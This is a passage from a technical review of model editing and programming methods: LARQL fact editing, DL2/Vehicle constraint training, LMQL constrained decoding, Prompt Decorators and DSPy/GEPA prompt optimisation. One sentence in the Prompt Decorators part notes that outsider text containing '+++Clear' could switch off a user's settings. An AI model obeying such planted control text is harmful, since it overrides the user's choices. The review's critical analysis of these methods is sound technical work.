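The Atlantis example does include one neighbouring fact. After compilation, the model completed "The capital of Atlantis is" with "Pose", the first piece of "Poseidon", at 56.91%. It still put Paris first for France, at 67.34%, and the README counts the neighbour as preserved. Other runs produced quite different numbers:

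| Run | New fact | Paris for France |
|---|---|---|
| README, after an edit about where one John Coyle lives | not given | 97.91% |
| Video, after the Atlantis edit | 99.98% | 81% |
| README, after the Atlantis edit and compilation | 56.91% | 67.34% |

The Atlantis edit is the most likely reason that Paris has a lower probability in the last two rows. Unlike the edit in the first row, it concerns a capital, and the balancer exists to limit this kind of spillover. But neither source gives the probability of Paris immediately before the Atlantis edit. The runs may also have used different software versions, numerical precision or prompt formats, so the drop of about 30 points can't be confidently attributed to the edit. Running INFER on the French prompt just before the INSERT would show whether the edit caused the drop.

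No one outside the project appears to have tested INSERT. Divinci AI, a company that sells customised AI, has a modified copy of the project, *LARQL*. The percentages it lists for Atlantis and Paris match those in Hay's README to two decimal places, so they don't amount to a replication.

### How edits hold up in ordinary use

The high success rates in the editing literature depend partly on how researchers test. Many older tests use teacher forcing, in which the software feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether it predicts each next piece. Suppose the correct answer to a question about Atlantis is "Poseidon", but an edited model begins with "Athens". The test marks the first piece wrong, then supplies "Pose" and gives the model credit for continuing with "idon". The test also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it misses any contradiction the model would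 have produced afterward.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited models by having them write answers freely, as they do for users. They built a benchmark from common question-answering datasets and applied one edit at a time. The editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases, against about 96% in earlier reports. With 1,000 edits in a row, current methods failed drastically. Each edit is fitted to a model that earlier edits have altered, and the small disturbances accumulate.

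LARQL's Atlantis test is open to a similar objection, because INFER shows only the next token. A probability of 56.91% for "Pose" means the model will probably start its answer correctly, but it doesn't show what the model will write in the next three sentences, or whether it would get the capital right in a conversation about Greek myths. The results from *Mirage* don't transfer directly, since Yang and colleagues didn't test LARQL, and its way of building a new feature differs from ROME's update. Still, LARQL would need a test with free-form answers to support a claim that it does better.

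Like ROME in the *ALOE* experiments, INSERT has to balance success on rephrasings against side effects. A broader gate makes the feature fire on more ways of asking about Atlantis, but also on more questions about France.

### Where the model behaves like a database

LARQL's files behave like a database. A user can look up feature 5067 in layer 25 and get the same vector every time. The base index never changes, so removing a patch restores the previous state exactly. A DIFF statement turns the differences between two indexes into a patch. These are advantages over fine-tuning, which produces a new set of weights and no readable record of the facts added.

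The comparison with a database is weaker for rows, because one feature can respond to several entities. Feature 9348 in layer 26 fires for Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain, so changing it for Italy may change it for the other three. A database query returns nothing when no row matches, but a search for the nearest gate vectors always returns something, and INFER always produces a next token, whether or not the weights encode the answer.

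A larger problem is that an edit may not carry over to related facts. In a table, a user who has stored Poseidon as the capital of Atlantis can also search the target column for Poseidon and find Atlantis. In the network, LARQL built the gate from the state for a prompt about Atlantis, so the feature may not fire when the prompt begins with Poseidon. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested such consequences with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about what follows from each. If a model learns that someone has a new brother, it should also update who the brother's siblings are. The editors tested, including ROME and MEMIT, often failed to update the related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, probably because the model can then reason from the fact as it reads.

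Deletion is where the most detailed outside test of LARQL comes in. In Divinci AI's *Deleting Paris from a Language Model*, the company deleted what it identified as the feature for Paris as a capital from Gemma 4 E2B, another small Google model. If *v* is the gate vector of that feature, scaled to length 1, the method changes every gate vector in the layer by

$$g_j \leftarrow g_j - \alpha\,(v \cdot g_j)\,v.$$

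With α = 1, the deleted feature's gate becomes zero, so the feature scores zero on every input. Every other gate loses its component along *v*. Before the edit, the feature had the highest score for the query, 18.10. Afterwards it was missing from the top 25, which follows from the formula, but Divinci AI counted it as success. The company doesn't report how the edited model completes "The capital of France is", which is the result that matters.

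It does report that the model answered three other prompts as before, and that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.02%. An edit that failed to remove the fact about France's capital would also pass these checks.

There is also some doubt about which feature the company deleted. Its label was the Korean word for Seoul, which Divinci AI attributes to sentences about South Korea in the training data. *Gemma 4 e2b — LarQL Vindex v0.2*, Divinci AI's documentation for the index, suggests a simpler explanation. The company couldn't get Gemma's tokenizer, the table that links token numbers to words, so it used one from Qwen 2.5, in which the same number usually stands for a different word. The label may therefore be unrelated to what the feature does. The company also found that the method fails on models with 1-bit weights, where it says other parts of the network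 compensate for the edit.

Even an edit that changes the answer may leave the fact in the network. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rephrasing the questions and looking for the old answer in the states of intermediate layers. They recovered the "deleted" facts 38% of the time. A network may hold the same fact in many features and in attention, and there is no list of places to check, whereas a database administrator can check every table and backup for a deleted row. Divinci AI's suggestion that such patches could prove compliance with the European right to erasure is therefore premature at best.

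Finally, much of what people want to change in a model can't be changed by inserting a triple. A user could type `INSERT ("assistant", "tone", "informal")`, and LARQL would build a feature that makes "informal" a more likely continuation of a prompt about the assistant's tone. But nothing in that procedure would make the model write informally. Honesty, caution about medical advice and skill at arithmetic have no single target word for a down vector to point to. According to Divinci AI, a model's beliefs about religion, for example, are spread over too many features and layers to change by editing just one. LARQL can express facts of the form "entity, relation, target", and the published tests support direct recall of a handful of them.

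## Training a network to satisfy logical constraints: DL2 and Vehicle

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) lets a user write a constraint on a network's behaviour as a logical formula. It translates the formula into a loss and trains the network on that loss to satisfy the constraint. The query languages of Grohe and colleagues only read a network, and LARQL changes one fact at a time, whereas a DL2 constraint can change how a network treats a whole class of inputs. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language in which one specification is used both to train a network and to prove that the trained network complies. The proof matters because networks trained on a constraint often still violate it.

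### From a formula to a loss

A DL2 constraint consists of comparisons between numbers, such as output probabilities, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A formula is either true or false, which doesn't tell gradient descent whether a small change in the weights would help. DL2 therefore gives each formula φ a loss *L*(φ) that measures how far it is from being true:

$$\begin{aligned}
L(s \le t) &= \max(s - t,\, 0)\\
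L(s \ne t) &= \xi \text{ if } s = t, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
L(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) &= L(\varphi) + L(\psi)\\
L(\varphi \text{ or } \psi) &= L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)
\end{aligned}$$

Here ξ is a fixed positive number. DL2 rewrites everything else in these terms. For example, *s* < *t* becomes "*s* ≤ *t* and *s* ≠ *t*". DL2 has no separate rule for negation, and instead moves it inwards until it reaches a comparison. Thus "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "(not φ) or (not ψ)", and "not (*s* ≤ *t*)" becomes *t* < *s*. No loss is negative, a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either one is, so *L*(φ) = 0 exactly when φ is true.

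Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and trucks, and a user wants "dog" to be at least as probable as "truck" for every picture of a cat. The constraint is $p_{\text{truck}} \le p_{\text{dog}}$. If the network gives one cat picture a probability of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "truck", the loss is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Gradient descent reduces this loss by lowering the probability of "truck" and raising that of "dog".

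The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. The slope of the loss is 0.35 for the truck logit, −0.26 for dog and −0.09 for cat. If a training step subtracted each slope from its logit, the probabilities would become 0.37 for truck, 0.28 for dog and 0.35 for cat, and the loss would fall to 0.10. A real step changes the network's weights instead, so it also affects the outputs for other pictures. Once dog is as probable as truck, the loss is zero and no longer changes the weights.

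If the user also wants the probability of "truck" to be at most 0.1, that condition has a loss of 0.4. Joining the two conditions with "and" gives a loss of 0.7, and joining them with "or" gives 0.12. DL2 adds the result to the ordinary loss for labelled examples, so the network learns from both the data and the constraint.

### Constraints on all nearby inputs

The most useful constraints cover inputs outside the training data. A user may want "dog" to stay ahead of "truck" even when every pixel of the picture changes slightly:

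$$\forall z\,\big(\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow p_{\text{truck}}(z) \le p_{\text{dog}}(z)\big),$$

where $\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. DL2 can't test every *z*, so it looks for the worst one:

1. It takes a batch of training pictures.
2. For each picture *x*, it keeps the weights fixed and runs gradient descent on the pixels, looking for a *z* that violates the constraint. For this search, the loss is that of the negated constraint. If a pixel has moved by more than ε, DL2 sets it back to the limit.
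3. It then changes the weights to reduce the loss of the constraint at the *z* it found.

The second step is called projected gradient descent. It can miss a violation, so the "for all" in the formula becomes "for the worst input found" in training.

### Results from 2019

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 on small sets of images, comparing networks trained with and without the constraint. This selection shows the range of their results for constraints on nearby or intermediate inputs:

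| Constraint | Dataset | Prediction accuracy, without → with | Constraint satisfied, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right class keeps a high probability | CIFAR-10 (objects) | 92.18% → 92.18% | 0% → 99.95% |
| Similar classes rank higher, such as truck above dog for a car | CIFAR-10 | 91.89% → 88.99% | 50.47% → 99.42% |
| Outputs change only slightly when inputs do | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 92.79% → 81.10% | 0% → 98.64% |
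| Outputs between two images lie between their outputs | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58% → 87.77% | 21.24% → 53.16% |

The 99.95% in the first row looks too high for a network with 92.18% accuracy. The constraint requires a high probability for the right class on all pictures near a given one, including the picture itself, so a network that satisfies it for 99.95% of pictures should classify at least that many correctly. If both figures describe the same pictures, either the search missed violations or the constraint was weaker than described. A weaker constraint is plausible, because the paper describes it as a minimum for the log-probability of the right class but lists that minimum as 0.52, and log-probabilities are never above zero. A logit can exceed 0.52, but a minimum for one logit doesn't stop another class from scoring higher.

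Constraints can also replace some labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups, such as "people", which covers baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The researchers used labels for only 20% of the training images. For another 60%, they required the total probability of each group to be close to either 0 or 1. This raised prediction accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4% and the share of test images that satisfied the constraint from 74.8% to 90.9%.

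In another experiment, a network learned to compute shortest distances in graphs of 15 points without seeing any correct answers. The constraint required, among other things, that each point be one step further from the start than one of its neighbours. The mean squared error was 0.103, against 0.090 for a network trained on the answers. The constraint worked so well because it almost defines shortest distance.

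Feedback was slow. For the robustness constraint on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 866 seconds instead of 14. At that rate, the full 200 passes would take about two days on the team's graphics card.

### Searching for inputs

DL2 also has an SQL-like mode that leaves the weights alone and looks for inputs. This query asks for a picture that differs only slightly from a given picture of a deer but that the network classifies as a truck (class 9):

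```
find i[32, 32, 3]
where i in [0, 255],
      class(NN(i)) = 9,
      ‖i - deer‖∞ < 25,
      ‖i - deer‖∞ > 5
```

DL2 turns the conditions into a loss and adjusts the pixels until the loss reaches zero or two minutes have passed. Across five image datasets, 785 of 830 such searches succeeded, usually within seconds. The searches failed mainly on ImageNet, which has the largest pictures. There, only 2 of the 30 searches for a picture close to a given one succeeded. A search can fail even if a picture that meets the conditions exists.

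### Vehicle: one specification for training and proof

A verifier can settle such questions for small networks by either proving that no violation exists or finding one. But verifiers, training software and proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) use different input formats. Daggitt and colleagues point out that engineers normally write the same requirement three times and have to trust that the versions agree. Vehicle compiles a single specification into a loss for the training library TensorFlow, queries for the verifier Marabou and code for the proof assistant Agda.

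Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. With *c* for the current reading, *p* for the previous one and *y* for the network's output, the specification requires

$$\forall c, p\,\big(|c| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |p| \le 3.25 \Rightarrow |y + 2c - p| < 1.25\big).$$

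In Vehicle's language, users can name the two conditions and state the requirement in one line, `forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x`.

If the car was 0.5 metres to one side and is now at 1 metre, then 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so *y* must lie between −2.75 and −0.25, which means the network has to steer back. If it outputs 0 instead, the total is 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.25, so the DL2 loss is 0.25.

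For verification, Vehicle uses Marabou to search for an input that makes the total too high or too low. The network takes rescaled readings, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 in Marabou's query. Vehicle does this conversion automatically and translates any violation back into metres. The rest of the argument is an Agda proof that any controller meeting the specification keeps the car on the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. If retraining changes the network file, the proof no longer checks.

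The result is a guarantee about the car, which no test of the network alone could give. The guarantee depends on a simple model of the road and the wind, and Agda relies on Vehicle's report that Marabou succeeded. Vehicle also can't verify every specification that users can write. It returns an error for nonlinear conditions and for a "there exists" nested inside a "for all", because Marabou can't handle them.

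### Passing an attack and passing a proof

Researchers have since tried many other translations from logic to loss. Several use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common language for defining these translations. Vehicle offers DL2 and four fuzzy logics.

All of them involve a compromise. In DL2, writing the same condition twice doubles its loss, although the meaning stays the same. Gödel logic, one of the fuzzy logics, avoids this by using the value of the less true condition as the value of an "and", but then training works on only that condition at each step. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no version of "and" can be unaffected by repetition and grouping while also always rewarding progress on every condition. Training with two formulas that mean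 the same thing can therefore produce different networks.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compared seven logics, including a new one of their own, QLL. They trained small image networks, attacked them with a search for violations, and then had Marabou check a random subset of the test images through Vehicle. "Undecided" means that Marabou reached no answer within 30 seconds. All figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs:

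| Constraint | Logic | Prediction accuracy | Survived attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing never loses to footwear, or the reverse | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite die faces | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| The right digit keeps the highest score | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
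| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

In the first row, the attack found violations for 0.2% of the images, while Marabou found them for about 32%. Gödel logic did even worse on the digits. Networks trained with it withstood 94.7% of attacks, but Marabou could not prove the constraint for any image.

The attack was weak partly because it used the same loss as training. DL2's loss is zero wherever the constraint holds, so a search that starts at a compliant image has no slope to follow. When the researchers attacked the DL2 networks with QLL's loss instead, the survival rate on the clothing constraint fell from 99.8% to 61.8%. QLL scores a comparison as a plain difference, so its loss keeps falling below zero as the margin grows. The attack can follow that slope from a compliant image, and training with this loss also pushes the network to build up a safety margin.

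The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DL2. The 2026 study searches for violations by maximising the loss of the constraint. The original DL2 method instead minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which, unlike the constraint's own loss, has a slope at compliant images. QLL also lacks DL2's exactness. With the setting in the table, two conditions that each hold by a margin of 0.05 have a combined loss of about 0.09, although a positive loss should mean a violation.

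The proofs were also slow. Training for all the experiments took about 3 days and 17 hours, and verification took 8 days and 19 hours, for networks with just two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels. For much larger networks, users currently have to rely on attacks, so they should at least run one that doesn't use the training loss.

Some networks satisfy a constraint by design. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) surveys networks with an extra layer that corrects the output. For the rule that every shark is a fish, such a layer can raise the score for "fish" to at least the score for "shark". The rule then holds for every input, but this method only suits rules about how outputs relate to each other, so it can't ensure that a picture keeps its label when a few pixels change.

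### When constraints and data conflict

A constraint can also make a network worse at its main task. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) required that outputs barely change when the input does. On Fashion-MNIST, DL2 raised the share of images that withstood an attack from 0.02% to 58.14%, but prediction accuracy fell from 89.79% to 79.22%. A fuzzy logic raised the share to 86.89%, but accuracy fell further, to 75.23%. On German traffic signs, training with DL2 on a constraint that grouped similar signs lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. That constraint probably conflicted less with the data, since 63.61% of the images already withstood the attack without it.

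The same trade-off appears in control systems. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a gliding drone to make only moderate corrections when the drone was close to its path. With DL2, this property held under attack in 95.31% of cases, compared with none before, but the controller's typical error rose from 3% to almost 9% of its output range. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drone, and the user cannot specify an acceptable error in the formula.

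A network can also satisfy an "if-then" rule by making the "if" part false. The 2024 comparison included a rule about MNIST digits made up of two if-then statements, one for even digits and one for odd, each of which should apply to about half of the images. After training with DL2, one of the statements was satisfied in this way 90.52% of the time, up from 55.54% without the constraint. With four of the fuzzy logics, the figure was 100%. The share of satisfied constraints counts all of these cases as successes, so users also need to know how often the "if" part was true.

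### Notions without a formula

Most of the constraints so far refer to the network's inputs or outputs, such as distances and class probabilities. DL2 could define "people" as a sum because baby, boy, girl, man and woman were all outputs of the network, but no sum of a language model's token probabilities defines "polite". Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision, where correctness often has no clear definition.

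A user could train a second network to score politeness and require the model's text to score at least 0.9. The formula is valid, but its meaning depends on the second network. Training would favour any text that scores highly, even if it isn't polite, and a proof would cover only the score. Training is also technically harder because a model writes by choosing one token after another, and gradients don't pass through those choices in the usual way.

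The condition "for all nearby inputs" also causes problems for text. A slightly altered picture is still a picture, but the region around the numbers that represent a sentence may contain no other valid sentence, as the 2025 framework paper notes. A proof about that region might therefore not cover rephrasings, which are the inputs users care about.

Logic suits language better when it relates one answer to another. The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues includes a system trained on the rule that if one sentence contradicts a second, the second also contradicts the first. Nobody has to define contradiction to state this rule. A similar constraint for a language model could require that the probability of answering "yes" to "Is Oslo north of Rome?" be no higher than that of answering "no" to "Is Rome north of Oslo?". If these were 0.9 and 0.6, the DL2 loss would be 0.3. But a model that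 gets both answers wrong can satisfy the constraint too, so it enforces consistency and not truth. (Rules about the form of a text, such as its length, don't need training, since LMQL can enforce them while the model writes.)

Rules can also help a language network learn, but they help less when part of the network has already been trained on a lot of text. *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* (Li and Srikumar, 2019) built rules into a network that answers questions about a paragraph. One rule made the network more likely to match a word in the question with a related word in the paragraph. This raised the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 57.5 to 61.5 with 10% of the training data and from 75.7 to 77.4 with all of it. When the network started from a component already trained on large amounts of text, the gain with all the data was only 0.2 points.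 Today's language models are trained on far more text, so rules of this kind would probably add little to their general ability.

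## Programming prompts and outputs: LMQL and DSPy

LMQL and DSPy let users program a language model without changing its weights. In an LMQL query, users specify the form the output must take, and software enforces it as the model generates text. In DSPy, users declare a task's inputs and outputs and supply a metric for scoring the results. An optimiser then searches for a prompt that scores well. DSPy can target anything users can score but offers no guarantees, while LMQL guarantees only the output's form.

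### A query with gaps

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, introduced LMQL, the Language Model Query Language. A query mixes prompt text with gaps in square brackets, which the model fills, and a `where` clause limits what may go into each gap. Queries can also contain Python code, such as loops. Here is a short one:

```
argmax
    "The capital of California is [CITY]. "
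    "Visitors go there for [REASON]."
from "gpt2-medium"
where
    CITY in ["Sacramento", "San Diego"] and
    len(words(REASON)) < 6
```

The first line makes the runtime, the software that executes the query, pick the most probable token at each step. With invented probabilities, the first gap fills up like this:

| Text so far | Most probable next tokens | Allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of California is | San 40%, Sacramento 30%, Los 20% | San, Sacramento | San |
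| … is San | Francisco 90%, Diego 5%, Jose 5% | Diego | Diego |
| … is San Diego | (any) | none | close the gap, add the full stop |

At each step, the runtime computes a mask *m*, which is 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid answer and 0 for the rest. It then rescales the model's probabilities:

$$P_C(t) = \frac{m_t\,P(t)}{\sum_s m_s\,P(s)}.$$

In the first step, "San" rises from 40% to 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and "Sacramento" from 30% to 43%. (A real mask would also allow fragments such as "Sac", because a model can spell a name in several ways.)

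For the second gap, the runtime treats the word count as a value that can only rise, so once the text has five words, the runtime blocks every token that would begin a sixth. If the model was about to write "its beaches, its zoo and its harbour", the text stops at "its beaches, its zoo and".

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that the mask never removes a token that could still lead to a valid result. But it may allow tokens that cannot lead to one, and then the runtime has to go back and try others.

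### Valid and wrong

A finished query guarantees that the city is on the list and that the reason has fewer than six words. LMQL can also guarantee that an answer is an integer, that it stops at a certain phrase or that it doesn't contain a certain word, but it can't guarantee that the answer is true. Without the `where` clause, the model would have answered "San Francisco". The clause changed this to another wrong answer, since California's capital is Sacramento.

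This happened because the mask works one token at a time. "San" had a high probability only because of "San Francisco", which the clause ruled out one step later. As whole answers, "Sacramento" has a probability of 30% and "San Diego" only 40% × 5% = 2%. LMQL's `distribute` clause scores complete answers this way, and would give "Sacramento" 94% and "San Diego" 6%. It works only if the list of answers is short enough to score every entry.

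A demonstration in the LMQL paper also ends in a valid but wrong answer. A painter sold eight large paintings at $60 and four small ones at $30 last month, and sells twice as much this month. The query passed each calculation to a calculator and required the final answer to be an integer. GPT-J correctly obtained 480 and 120, then answered 480 instead of 1,200. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure in small models "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema specifies the output's format.

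Constraints also can't control tone or intent. A user can ban a list of rude words, but the output can still be rude without them. To change the tone, users have to ask for a different one in the prompt or use another method, such as steering.

### The cost of constrained decoding

This masking, generally called constrained decoding, has since spread far beyond LMQL. Developers mostly use it to make models produce JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs. It may slow output and make answers worse.

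Constraining a model's output to a grammar now adds little time. According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), the extra time goes into preparing the grammar once and computing a mask for every token. Software can do both while the model is running. *XGrammar* (2024) could compute a mask for JSON in under 40 microseconds. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports computing masks about 30 times faster than the best competitor for JSON, and 300 to 700 times faster for programming languages. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion weights, with five repeats per setting, and found that requiring JSON slowed output by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The researchers had predicted that it would at least halve the speed when a server handles eight or more requests at once.

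Worse answers are the more serious problem, but the mask causes only a small part of it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. On the reasoning tasks, asking six open models for a format lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The closed models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average. But a mask can still reduce accuracy sharply in particular cases. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on mathematics in free text. It lost 2.7 points when asked for XML, another data format, and 59.4 points when a mask enforced the XML.

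Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions a mask can't lower expected accuracy. If $Y^*$ is the right answer and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to it, then

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ exceeds 1. In the California example, a model that samples its answer instead of always taking the top token would say "Sacramento" 43% of the time with the mask and 30% without it. The proof requires that the constraint allow the right answer and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. In experiments with eleven open models, masks matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same.

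The two studies are compatible, because a mask that also covers the reasoning can exclude a useful line of thought. The best remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the answer. When Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write a text first and then convert it to the typesetting format LaTeX, the loss in writing quality fell from 13.7 points to 6.1. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines the free and constrained stages in one pass, switching the mask on when the model produces a trigger. Every output was valid, and the method added only 5 to 20 tokens. But in a simpler version, the trigger sometimes came too early and cut the reasoning short, which lowered results on school mathematics problems by over 30%.

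### Prompt Decorators

*Prompt Decorators* (Kalami Heris, 2025) proposes a shorthand for instructions that a mask can't express. A user puts commands such as `+++Tone(style=formal)` or `+++Debate` above a request, and the model is supposed to adjust its tone or present several positions before it concludes. Some of the twenty decorators stay active for a whole conversation. They are declarative and easy to reuse, but a model may interpret them differently from one session to the next, as Kalami Heris acknowledges. Even `+++OutputFormat(format=json)` is only a request unless other software enforces it. Text from an outsider could also contain `+++Clear` and switch off the user's settings. Kalami Heris judged worked scenarios qualitatively, without scores, and did not test whether decorators work better than the same instructions in plain English.

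### DSPy: a task and a metric

DSPy, a Python framework that began at Stanford, automates the search for a good prompt. A program that classifies reviews looks roughly like this:

```
classify = dspy.Predict("review -> sentiment")

def metric(example, prediction):
    return example.sentiment == prediction.sentiment

optimizer = dspy.GEPA(metric=metric)
better = optimizer.compile(classify, trainset=reviews)
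```

The first line declares the input and the output, and DSPy turns it into a simple prompt. The metric gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The optimiser then looks for a prompt with a higher average score. A program can also have several modules, each with its own prompt, for instance one that writes a search query and one that answers from the results. If Π stands for all the prompts, Φ for the program and μ for the metric, the goal is

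$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\, m)\big],$$

where *x* is an input and *m* is whatever the metric needs to judge the output, such as the right answer. The optimiser has to stay within a budget of rollouts. One rollout is one run of the program on one example, including the scoring. (The same formula can cover weights as well as prompts, and a project called dspy-wsp takes the approach in that direction.)

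Teaching the classifier to recognise sarcasm still takes labelled examples, as with Overton, but the result is an instruction that users can read and edit.

Optimisers differ in what they change. MIPROv2, a widely used one, proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for a module and searches for the best combination. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, rewrites only the instructions. It works as follows:

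1. GEPA splits the training data into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the original program on every example in the selection set.
2. It picks a program from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the original.
3. It picks one module and runs the program on three examples from the feedback set. It records the model's reasoning, the scores and any comments from the metric, such as "labelled negative because the praise is sarcastic".
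4. A language model reads the current prompt and these records and writes a new prompt. Its instructions tell it to include specific facts about the task and any strategy that worked.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new version to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. Otherwise it discards it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, and returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

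In step 2, GEPA picks a candidate at random, favouring those that score best on the most examples. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three examples, and candidate B scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. A has the better average, but B is the best on the third example and may contain a useful idea, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this method reached an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 when the optimiser always developed the candidate with the best average.

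GEPA changes the prompts a great deal. In one program that answers questions requiring two searches, the prompt for the second search was originally "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is more than a page long, with examples and instructions to look for what the first search missed. For instance, if the first search found the population of a single parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

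### Optimised prompts against the alternatives

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights (here through a LoRA adapter). All scores are for Qwen3 8B on test questions:

| Task | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
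| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 20.00 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task. GEPA beat it on five of the six tasks with far fewer, and matched GRPO's best validation score after only 243 to 1,179 rollouts. GEPA's gains are largest where the original prompt didn't explain how to do the task, as in the two search tasks. Changing the weights worked better on competition mathematics, where a better description of the task helps less. However, the AIME test has only 30 problems, which the model attempted five times each, so the 6-point gap amounts to about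 two problems.

The comparison doesn't show that prompt optimisation beats reinforcement learning in general. The researchers note that other projects train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so GRPO might have kept improving with more training. They also report a single score for each method and task, without the variation between repeated runs. Training all the weights instead of an adapter produced a similar gap, but they tested this only on HoVer.

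On GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, GEPA raised the average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for another optimiser, TextGrad. GEPA's runs on all six tasks cost $86. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B averaged 62.0 when used on GPT-4.1 mini. A LoRA adapter couldn't be transferred between these models, because it fits only the weights it was trained with.

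IFBench tests whether models follow instructions such as "answer only with yes or no". Optimising prompts with GEPA improved Qwen3 8B's score by less than 2 points. LMQL could guarantee that the model follows this particular instruction by using masking to restrict its answer to those two words.

There is much less evidence about how optimised prompts compare with those written by a skilled person, since GEPA's starting prompts were often a single bare sentence. Ruksana, Kurra and Baradwaj (2026) claim in *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy-Based Declarative Learning* that DSPy improves factual accuracy by 30–45% over manual prompts and other standard methods. But their only table of results, which shows gains of 8.5 to 10.6 points, is too limited to settle the comparison because it covers three questions about customer feedback and doesn't give the number of runs.

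GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the selection set. It drew on only 79 to 737 rollouts per task to rewrite prompts before reaching its best result.

### When text stops improving

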